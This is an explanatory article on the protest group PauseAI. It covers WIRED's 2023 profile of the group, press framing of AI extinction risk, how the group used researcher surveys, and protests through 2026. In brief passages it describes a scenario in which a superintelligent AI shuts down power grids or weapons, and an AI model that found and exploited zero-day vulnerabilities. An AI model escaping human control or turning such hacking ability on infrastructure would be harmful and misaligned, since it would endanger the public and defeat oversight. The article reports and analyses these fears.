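# WIRED's 2023 profile of PauseAI and press coverage of protests against AI extinction risk

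## How PauseAI began and what it argued in 2023

PauseAI is a protest and advocacy group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. Joep Meindertsma, a software engineer, founded it in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. Later that year, WIRED profiled the group in a feature by Morgan Meaker, "Meet the AI Protest Group Campaigning Against Human Extinction".

PauseAI's main claim is that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The group most fears superintelligence, AI that is far more capable than people at almost all mental tasks. It wants governments to agree on and impose an international pause on training more powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely. The pause would apply only to developers of frontier AI, the most capable general systems at a given time,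 and would not affect most other software.

### The letter, the statement and the summit

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from enormous amounts of it and can then answer questions or write computer code. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to set up, published an open letter in response. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures when the letter reached the news a week later, and it now has 31,810.

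The letter asked for less than its title suggests. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that research in general could continue, as could the use of systems already on the market. The signers were worried about propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as extinction.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued on 30 May, carried a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build these systems. The statement proposes no policy, which presumably made it easier for people who wanted quite different things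 to sign.

Critics thought the focus on AI extinction risk was a diversion. Goudarzi (2023) quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract from data theft, energy use and bias.

On 7 June the British government announced that it would hold the first global summit on AI safety that autumn. The announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, promised talks on measures "to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI" but did not mention a pause. It also advertised £900 million for computing capacity and an AI sector with 50,000 jobs.

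### The first protests

Meindertsma, who ran a technology company, started PauseAI between the letter and the statement. According to PauseAI's *About Us* page, he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the existential risk. The group had nearly 300 members when Euronews published Khatsenkova's *Could AI lead us to extinction?* in mid-June.

PauseAI held its first public action on 23 May outside the Microsoft Innovation Center on Rue Montoyer in Brussels. The group chose Microsoft because the company had put $13 billion into OpenAI and, in the group's view, was racing Google and Anthropic at the expense of safety (PauseAI, 2023). PauseAI thought Microsoft was well placed to support a pause, but its main demand was that governments, and the European Union in particular, organise a summit on the risks of AI and pause development until society is prepared.

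In June, Michael Huang organised a protest in Melbourne. Samoylov (2023), of the Campaign for AI Safety, told supporters that several activists had taken part. They protested against OpenAI's pursuit of superintelligence and called on governments to intervene.

The London protest, on 29 June, went to the Office for AI, a government unit at 100 Parliament Street in Westminster. Britain had already promised a summit, so PauseAI went further and asked the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to pause the development of more dangerous AI in the UK before the summit met. PauseAI also pointed to a contradiction in British policy. Sunak had said that the government's new AI safety taskforce should "dramatically speed up UK AI capability", while Ian Hogarth, whom he had picked to lead it, had just called in the Financial Times for slowing the AI race down.

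PauseAI contradicted itself on national pauses. In Brussels it had argued that a national pause was difficult because no country wants to go first, and Meindertsma told Euronews much the same in mid-June. Two weeks later the group asked Britain to go first. The London protesters replied that a national pause would set a precedent and make a global one more likely. They may have been right, but they offered no evidence, and a British pause would have applied to Google DeepMind's London headquarters while leaving OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic free to continue in the United States.

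### From a risk to a summit

The argument in the Brussels press release has four steps:

1. AI researchers, and the heads of AI companies too, think there is a serious chance that AI will end humanity, and AI is improving faster than forecasters expected.
2. No company will stop alone, because its competitors would overtake it.
3. Governments must therefore impose the pause, but a country that pauses alone has the same problem as the company.
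4. So governments have to agree on a pause together, and a summit is where they could do it.

The part about competition holds up best. It describes a collective action problem, in which every company might prefer that all of them stop, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. The companies' behaviour fits this description, since their heads signed a statement that ranked the risk from AI with nuclear war and then went on building AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, rests on the same reasoning and would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.

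But a government that suspects its rivals will cheat has as much reason to keep developing AI after a summit as before it, unless someone can check what the others are training and penalize cheating. The March letter at least included the word "verifiable". The Brussels release doesn't mention inspection or enforcement, the issues on which a real agreement would be hardest to reach.

It also doesn't follow from researchers seeing a serious risk that development should stop, and most of the researchers did not draw that conclusion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed AI researchers in the autumn of 2023 and asked which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. However, 70% thought society should give safety research higher priority.

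### Half of AI researchers, and 10%

In its Brussels release, PauseAI wrote that half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance that superhuman AI will mean the end of humanity. It asked whether readers would board a plane if half of the engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing.

The figures match the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and got 738 replies (17%). It asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of those who answered, 48% gave the last outcome at least a 10% chance.

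AI Impacts also asked two smaller random groups more direct questions. It asked 149 people for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. It asked another 162 people for the probability that a human failure to control AI would cause the same catastrophe, and the median answer was 10%. The second event is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely. AI Impacts suggested that the discrepancy might come from chance differences between the groups, or from the common tendency to find a specific story more believable than a vague one.

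PauseAI took its numbers from a survey but simplified them. "Half of AI researchers" means about half of the minority who replied, and "the end of humanity" refers to a category that also includes permanent disempowerment and anything else respondents considered extremely bad. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method, the survey's leader concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low.

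The bigger problem is that the figure summarises respondents' opinions and doesn't measure the risk itself. In the 2022 answers to the five-outcome question, the extremely bad outcome had a median of 5%, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and a mean of 14%. A quarter of respondents gave it 0%. All of these are correct summaries of the same replies, and PauseAI picked the 14% mean, which sounds most like a warning. Aircraft engineers can test parts until they break and compare their estimates with decades of flight records, and crashes will show if they are badly wrong. Estimates of the risk from superhuman AI can't be checked this way, because nobody has a record of civilisations that built it.

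Grace and colleagues acknowledge that there are no established methods for making such judgments well, and that their respondents know AI but have no special skill at forecasting. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% band among people who attended an event at Harvard, on a slightly altered version of a question to which AI researchers had answered 5%. The attendees had chosen to come, and AI had advanced a good deal between the two surveys, so the gap is little help in judging which group is closer to the truth. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers from 241 AI models, but these don't measure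 the risk any more than the human answers do.

Some researchers object to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round. He argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI could cause it. AI Impacts has a decent answer to the related suspicion that worried people were more likely to respond. Its invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This is some evidence against a skewed sample, but it doesn't show that the guesses are accurate.

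The 2023 survey was far larger, with 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15%. On the five-outcome question, the share who gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. On three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment, the share who gave at least 10% was between 41% and 51%. By the end of the year, "half" was therefore at the top of the range, but not absurd.

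The aeroplane comparison still makes a reasonable case for caution. If engineers had no test data and half of them gave the plane a 10% chance of crashing, a sensible passenger would want them to run some tests before take-off, even if the 10% wasn't accurate. PauseAI's point is stronger for superhuman AI because nobody can opt out of it, whereas passengers can refuse to board. But the comparison leaves out the possible benefits. Survey respondents gave an extremely good outcome an average probability of 24%, higher than they gave an extremely bad one.

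### From 2% to 98%

For London, the group changed its statistic, writing that AI safety researchers' estimates of the risk of human extinction ranged from 2% to 98%, with an average of 30%. It cited the "Existential risk from AI survey."

That informal 2021 survey went to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, including staff at OpenAI and at research institutes that specialise in the subject. Forty-four of them replied, about 38%. People who choose a career in preventing AI catastrophe are more likely than most to expect one, and the person who ran the survey warned against drawing strong conclusions from it.

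The survey's respondents estimated the chance that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, in one question because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and in the other because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. Neither question was about extinction. The means were about 30% and 40%, and the medians were 20% and 30%. PauseAI's average is the mean for the question about safety research. One respondent complained that the wording could cover a future that is wonderful but might have been even better. Presenting these answers as estimates of human extinction was a mistake, and a worse one than anything in the aeroplane passage. The range of 2% to 98% was the honest part of the sentence, since an average mostly hides such wide disagreement among specialists.

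The disagreement has continued into 2026, when *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* collected recent estimates from current and former employees of the leading companies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates are alarming and come from well-informed people, but they differ in timeframe and conditions, so averaging them would repeat the error of the London release.

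### What Meindertsma expected

Meindertsma told Euronews in June 2023 that there was "a real chance" that someone would invent a superintelligent machine "in the next couple of months", and that this would be the end of humanity as we know it.

As of December 2026, more than three years later, nobody has built an AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental tasks. That doesn't strictly disprove his claim, since he only said there was a chance, but the claim was hard to defend even when he made it. PauseAI's favourite statistic came from researchers who had put only a 10% chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2029.

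But AI researchers were badly wrong in the other direction. In late 2023 they expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of AI-written mathematics, and mathematicians were soon asking in public what would become of their profession. Meindertsma had the date wrong, but he was closer than many of the experts on the general speed of AI progress.

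His more concrete fear now looks more plausible. He told Euronews that he was most afraid of AI finding zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't know about and so have had no time to fix. Companies and governments might connect AI to power grids or weapons, and a superintelligent system could then shut them down. In May 2023, PauseAI had conceded that GPT-4 could not hack effectively, but guessed that the skill might be only a few innovations away.

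Just under three years later, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser without human guidance. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, called it a step up on earlier models, most clearly in simulated multi-stage attacks.

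*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence in June on how big a step the model was. It combined about fifteen tests into one index and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The evidence was less clear on finding flaws, the part that worried Meindertsma. Twenty-one organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This uncertainty hardly matters for Meindertsma's forecast, because if older models were already good at finding unknown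 flaws, his fear had come true sooner.

The damage so far has been more ordinary than he imagined. In early November 2026, officials saw a surge in the discovery of flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did report "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But the agency also found that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly everything it had seen, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Human attackers, some of them criminals and some working for states, were using AI to exploit flaws that should have been fixed long ago, and to do it faster and more cheaply.

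The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The power grid may be among the targets.

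## The WIRED article and how the press presented the group in 2023

WIRED, an American technology magazine, profiled PauseAI when the group was less than eight months old. Morgan Meaker's "Meet the AI Protest Group Campaigning Against Human Extinction" (2023) covers the group's founder and its first protests, and the headline presents them as a campaign about extinction. This account is based on the headline and other people's descriptions of the article, not its text.

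### The headline

WIRED's headline used the word "Meet," which is how magazines introduce people their readers have never heard of, and did not name PauseAI. WIRED called PauseAI a protest group, which was accurate but incomplete. Khatsenkova reported for Euronews in June that the group was also lobbying the European Union.

The rest of the headline describes the cause in the group's own terms. A more sceptical editor could have written that the group "fears" extinction or "claims" that AI could cause it, but WIRED did not distance itself from the protesters in this way. The literal wording could also seem faintly comic, because hardly anybody campaigns *for* human extinction. The headline leaves out the pause that the group wanted from governments, which is the part people actually disagree about.

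In its list of press coverage, PauseAI describes a WIRED piece as an "article on PauseAI and the protests" but gives it another title, "Pause AI Is a New Protest Movement Focused on Existential Risk". This may be an alternative headline for the same article, since publishers often write a separate one for search engines. It names the group, replaces "extinction" with the broader technical term "existential risk", and calls the group a "movement", which was generous for such a small organisation.

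PauseAI could accept the label "protest group". When the newsletter Transformer later published a guide to such organisations, however, a commenter writing for PauseAI complained that the title called them "anti-AI" and asked for a different one. The guide is now titled *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, and a note explains that not all of the groups oppose every form of AI.

A headline can't show whom Meaker interviewed, how much room the sceptics got or whether the tone was respectful, and reporters often don't write their own headlines. WIRED's other articles don't settle these questions either, because the magazine has no single line on extinction. In March 2023, two months before PauseAI existed, it published Steven Levy's "How to Start an AI Panic", which The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* describes as a scathing article about a presentation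 on AI's dangers. In November 2026 it ran a feature with a headline beginning "The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot", according to a list of press appearances in AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fire?*.

People have mostly used the profile as a reference. An online encyclopaedia's entry on PauseAI cites it for the group's founding, and PauseAI lists it along with coverage of a later protest at OpenAI and an article the group wrote for Time. The loudest critics of AI extinction coverage in 2023 wrote little about PauseAI and focused on better-known people and richer organisations.

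### Euronews in June

The Euronews headline, "Could AI lead us to extinction? This activist group believes so", is more careful than WIRED's because it attributes the belief to the group, but the article itself is written with less skepticism.

Khatsenkova's article runs to about 600 words. She opens by asking whether AI could destroy humanity, and answers that PauseAI thinks it could. She mentions job losses and disinformation next, but only as familiar fears that PauseAI's concerns go beyond. Quotations from Joep Meindertsma make up about a quarter of the text, and much of the rest paraphrases him. The Center for AI Safety's statement comes near the end, under a subheading on 350 experts sounding the alarm. Two sentences on sceptics follow. The first cites unnamed people who think AI is too underdeveloped to threaten humanity, and that biased and incorrect answers matter more for now. The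 second reports that Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, mocked the statement as technology leaders overpromising their product. The article ends with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supporting regulation.

Nobody in the report responds to Meindertsma's forecast that superintelligence might be possible within months. The sceptics respond to the experts' statement, which contains no dates. A comment from an AI researcher would have shown readers how unusual his timing was. The line below the headline makes this worse by describing PauseAI's warning as the latest of several "raised by experts in the artificial intelligence field", but Meindertsma said he had been working on a "database thing". The statement's 350 signatories had relevant expertise but had not endorsed a pause.

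Still, Khatsenkova asked how the catastrophe might happen, which reports on the big open letters often didn't do. She included Meindertsma's hacking scenario, so readers could judge whether it was believable.

Other news outlets had also led with extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) described his surprise at headlines such as the BBC's "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn". Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, had signed the statement, but he did not believe that AI could drive humanity extinct. He thought he was endorsing the view that AI is a serious risk, comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. The headlines were fair, since the statement explicitly mentions extinction. But his complaint shows that the number of signatures overstated how many experts feared extinction, and few readers could have known that.

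CJR, a magazine about journalism, drew a bolder conclusion the following week. It granted that experts might not agree on the threat, but said their debate seemed to make AI "an existential question", and that journalists might have to get used to covering it in those terms. This is a poor rule for editors, because experts debate many things that turn out to be unimportant, and a debate is a reason for reporters to cover both sides rather than adopt one side's vocabulary.

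### How alarmed was the press?

Two profiles can't show how newspapers in general treated AI, and the best large study of the period includes neither. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. The articles date from the six months before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The period ends on 31 May 2023, eight days after PauseAI's first protest.

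The researchers used a program to label the "semantic frames" in the 49,120 sentences that mention AI. A semantic frame is the kind of situation a word calls up. "Warning", for example, calls up a speaker and something to be warned about. The researchers then compared how common each frame was before and after the launch. This is more informative than counting positive and negative words because it separates a sentence about a warning from one about a theft or a weapon.

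AI coverage grew from an average of 132 articles a month to 842, a bit more than sixfold, although the study's abstract gives a tenfold rise. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became three times as common relative to other frames. Two annotators also read 400 of the sentences that contained such a frame, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. These percentages apply only to sentences with a danger-related frame, not to AI coverage as a whole.

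Most of the new alarm was about dangers other than extinction. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of it to particular misuses, such as fraud, abuse and cheating in exams. Vague or very broad threats roughly doubled as a share of the danger sentences, and some of those may have been about the end of humanity. The share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do a wide range of tasks as well as people, stayed at about 1.9%. But because the total number of articles had grown so much, the number mentioning it rose from 15 to 100, so a regular reader of the news came across the idea far more often.

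Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, looked specifically at extinction. A search of British newspapers from the six months after ChatGPT's launch found 423 articles, of which 196, from 33 newspapers, were relevant. Most of these mentioned existential risk only in passing. Horváthová chose five, one each from the Daily Mail, the Independent, the Guardian, the Times and the Herald in Scotland, for critical discourse analysis, which is close reading to identify whose interests a text's language serves.

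In these articles, the writers typically quoted somebody influential on the danger and then changed the subject, saying little about how AI would kill anyone. They relied on a few men, such as Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton, and only the Guardian's writer seriously questioned the motives of people who give such warnings. The dissertation concludes that British news media sensationalised the risk.

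Five articles are too few to support that conclusion, especially as the Guardian piece dismissed the apocalypse and the Times piece argued that humans were still in control. Horváthová declares left-wing politics and opposition to talk of distant AI catastrophes, and says the media's focus on apocalyptic futures prompted the research. The dissertation also wrongly names the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the founder of the Future of Life Institute. The observation about passing mentions is more reliable, because it draws on all 196 articles. Unlike most of those articles, the Euronews report was about extinction throughout, and its main source was somebody most readers had never heard of.

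A later, larger study also found that the press reported more on other harms than on extinction. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used an OpenAI model to identify and classify the harms reported in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the American articles, 37.3% covered social, economic or environmental harms, while 20% covered safety failures and limitations. The safety category includes chatbots with weak guardrails as well as AI that destroys humanity, so extinction must have had a smaller share. Right-leaning American outlets in particular raised it, while left-leaning ones wrote more about systems that didn't work well. However, the researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, and paywalled newspapers may have emphasised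 different harms.

### Panic or advertising

Critics of the coverage complained that journalists had spread fears of extinction without questioning them, and also that they had repeated whatever the AI industry told them. These complaints seem hard to reconcile.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, made her case about the coverage of extinction in *2023*, a Techdirt review of what she called the year of AI panic. Her evidence includes TIME's cover of 12 June, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY", and a run of apocalyptic opinion pieces. By her count, organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI. One of them, Open Philanthropy, supplied more than 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funds.

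Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, also by Weiss-Blatt, adds that alarming stories about AI attract readers, which gives editors a motive to run them. A Guardian journalist reported that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best case. Ian Hogarth's essay on slowing the AI race was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. Weiss-Blatt also cites a study of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13% concerned positive uses of AI. According to Horváthová, the same study put 37% of headlines under "impending danger".

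This is good evidence that frightening stories sold and that well-funded people supplied them, but weaker evidence that reporters were uncritical, because the headline study counts danger of every kind and an opinion page is supposed to print opinions. Some of the journalists Weiss-Blatt interviewed also had a reasonable defence. Ryan Heath, formerly of Axios, pointed out that congratulating a company on its AI holds nobody to account. But Weiss-Blatt's advice to newsrooms, to ask who is giving a warning and who pays for their work, is sensible even for people who share the fear. Khatsenkova told readers who Meindertsma was and that he had taken a break from his job, but not how PauseAI was funded.

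Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) makes the same complaint about a documentary, accusing it of absorbing the panic instead of investigating it.

More systematic research supports the complaint about industry. Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, summarised it in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. In 2018 nearly 60% of British news articles about AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements, and 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found few critical voices in the established press, and a review of 30 studies found largely positive, business-minded coverage. Nielsen acknowledges that this work mostly predates the chatbot boom, and that British headlines afterwards alternated between promise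 and imminent danger. In 2024 Loewinger's *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine* still accused technology reporters of falling for whatever Silicon Valley promoted.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found more tension and doubt than simple hype, and frequent comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change. But the newspapers treated AI's arrival as inevitable, which Magalhães thinks served the big technology companies. He would have liked more space for people calling for radical resistance to how companies were rolling AI out. He may not have had PauseAI in mind, but readers of a profile of the group at least learn that some people want to stop AI development and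 think it can be done.

Both complaints can be true of the same article. The heads of leading AI companies had signed the extinction statement, so a reporter who repeated it without question was both spreading fear and passing on an industry message. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* connects the two in its title. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* goes further, arguing that company heads saw the power of the extinction story and pushed it, and that journalists probably found it easier to relate to than statistical bias. That is a guess about motives, and it doesn't explain PauseAI, which had no product to sell and had held its first protest outside a Microsoft building. Euronews printed Whittaker's joke about technology executives overpromising in a story about people who wanted those executives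 to stop.

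## How the protests and their coverage changed from late 2023 to 2026

### A few dozen people

Britain held its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London, on 1 and 2 November 2023. PauseAI held an international day of protest on 21 October and announced a protest at Bletchley Park for the summit's opening day, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety 6* (2023).

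The October protests were planned for seven places in six countries, and the group's demands were stricter than in the spring. Its announcement, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, told politicians not to let companies build a superintelligence at all. It also called for regulation and hardware restrictions that apply before training starts. This was an improvement on the Brussels press release in May, because governments can at least try to track computer chips.

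The record for the "largest ever" protest was easy to break. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, recalls in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) that until about spring 2025 the group's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. PauseAI protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco office in February 2024 and in thirteen countries that May, but a protest held in many countries can still draw very few people in each. A protest in February 2025 was smaller than earlier ones. Miller says he was busy and put much less work into it.

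In June 2025 about 60 volunteers came to London for PauseAI's first training conference. *PauseCon London 2025* said the event would end with the group's largest protest to date. A few dozen people protested at Google DeepMind, which they accused of breaking its safety commitments. In August PauseAI UK published an open letter to the company's head, Demis Hassabis, signed by more than 60 British politicians. Google had not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter. The politicians' demand was small and checkable, and Google ended up meeting it, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

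### Three hundred in King's Cross

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against the harms AI is already causing. They walked from OpenAI's office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta.

Estimates of the crowd differ widely. PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 marchers. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* gives an estimate of 300 at the peak and Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, which includes people at a discussion afterwards. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer for the climate group remembers marching with "thousands".

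The first two figures are compatible, since one is for a single moment and the other for a whole day. Miller concedes that even the 300 is highly uncertain, because the crowd was too big for anyone to see all of it at once. "Thousands" doesn't fit any of the other evidence.

The marchers wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause. Hassabis had already said he would in principle. The demand was shrewd, given PauseAI's argument that a company that stops alone would fall behind. A promise to pause if competitors also pause avoids that problem, although a promise "in principle" doesn't commit a company to much.

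PauseAI's statistics had not improved as much. Its press release quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that "most experts" put the chance of extinction between 10% and 50% if companies succeed in building superintelligence. The large 2023 survey of AI researchers does not show this. Russell's condition that companies succeed makes a higher estimate reasonable, but the survey did not ask about that case.

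Miller reported that attendance at the group's protests had been doubling roughly every seven months. He expected this to continue, because better AI would worry more people and PauseAI would be there to organise them. A commenter on his post objected that the February 2025 protest had broken the trend, and that PauseAI could claim only some of the people at a joint march. Miller mostly agreed and said that nobody should take the seven-month figure seriously.

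His explanation for the poor turnout in February damages the theory more than the turnout does. He wrote that attendance always depends strongly on how much work goes into organising, and AI did not get worse that winter. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, an American organiser's account, also points to organising. It says that virtually everyone came because they knew somebody else who was going, and that most of them had skipped earlier protests, including PauseAI's.

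Miller estimated that PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who worked behind the scenes for more than three hours a month and perhaps 100 who would reliably turn up when asked. The group cost around £100,000 a year to run.

### One march, two reporters

In 2023 Euronews described PauseAI's concerns by interviewing Joep Meindertsma. The concerns at the King's Cross march were too varied for one interview to cover. Transformer found picture-book illustrators with a flag that called AI "the thief of everything", and a musician who wanted the state to license legitimate uses. Many people brought up data centres and the water they use. One speaker talked about winning a lawsuit against Apple and hardly mentioned AI. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe but still named extinction as his main worry.

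Transformer presents this variety as a promising sign, possibly the start of a mass movement, while admitting that the coalition might be hard to hold together. The article has more evidence of the difficulty than of the promise. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military AI was prominent in the news that week, but the protesters whom the reporter asked about it had not been following it. This suggests that the organisers had reached people outside the usual AI safety circles, and that many of those people had come about something else.

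In the Spectator, a conservative British magazine, Lloyd Evans described the same march from inside the crowd and made it sound ridiculous. The marchers slowed a number 73 bus to a crawl and halted three lanes of traffic near Euston Road, and an ambulance with its siren on was stuck for a few minutes, "but no one cared". Evans wrote that the anti-robot movement had turned its own followers into robots when the leader taught the crowd to answer "It's not too late" with "To regulate".

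Transformer's reporter saw much the same things, writing that the march "briefly" stopped traffic on a major road and describing the chanting outside Meta as a rousing exchange about whether the companies could be trusted with people's jobs, data and children. Evans includes the ambulance, which readers would want to know about, but Transformer's reporter explains what the marchers wanted, which readers need even more. The joke about robots could be made equally well about any chanting crowd.

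Miller lists MIT Technology Review, the Independent and the Wall Street Journal among the publications that covered the march. PauseAI had wanted such coverage since 2023, but now had to share it with people who had other complaints. Miller's strategy is to focus on human-level and superhuman AI and to treat fears about jobs or autonomous weapons as stepping stones towards extinction. He likes the name PauseAI partly because it makes the main demand hard to weaken.

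### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026, somebody attacked the home of OpenAI's Sam Altman. The suspect had been active on PauseAI's Discord chat server. PauseAI and another group, Stop AI, condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member.

Stop AI is more confrontational than PauseAI. It wants a permanent ban on superhuman AI, and its activists have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices and accepted arrest for it. PauseAI wants a temporary halt and relies on lawful marches, letters and meetings with politicians. Blocking a door is illegal but far less serious than attacking someone's home, and both groups reject violence.

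The statement about membership may well be true, but a membership list can't show who has been influenced by the group's message, and a group with an open chat forum can't vouch for everyone who joins it. Activity on a server doesn't show that the message caused the attack either, since people often look for a forum that matches beliefs they already have.

Critics argue that talk of extinction encourages violence. They say a listener who believes a handful of executives are about to get everyone killed could see attacking one of them as self-defence, and that only one listener in a million has to think this way for an attack to happen. The groups reply that they are committed to non-violence and give frightened people something lawful to do. Miller calls PauseAI UK's commitment absolute and says the group deliberately uses a more measured tone than most campaigners.

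PauseAI's argument from 2023 is a better reply. If competition prevents any one company from stopping, then hurting the head of one company won't stop AI either, because the others will carry on. Only governments can impose a pause, and they are less likely to listen to a movement that voters associate with violence. Anyone who accepts the whole argument has a strong practical reason not to hurt Altman, as well as the moral one.

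That may not reassure Altman, since a person can take in the frightening half of an argument and ignore the rest. But the critics' point doesn't show the warnings are false. People who believe a technology could kill everyone can hardly be expected to keep quiet, though they should be accurate. When Meindertsma said in 2023 that superintelligence might be only months away, he also implied, probably unintentionally, that ordinary politics would be too slow.

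### September 2026

Until the autumn, protesters were among the people most willing to talk about extinction in public. Then current and former employees of the AI companies began to do so too. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The same day Evan Hubinger of Anthropic published his estimate of the chance of extinction within a decade. Within a week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must slow down, and Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI.

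PauseAI UK protested at the gates of Downing Street on 15 September. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), an article in a local London newspaper, reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign in the days before the protest. "Suddenly the message clicks," Miller told Foot. He recalled that he and one other campaigner had been the only people at the UK group's first protest, outside Google DeepMind in 2023.

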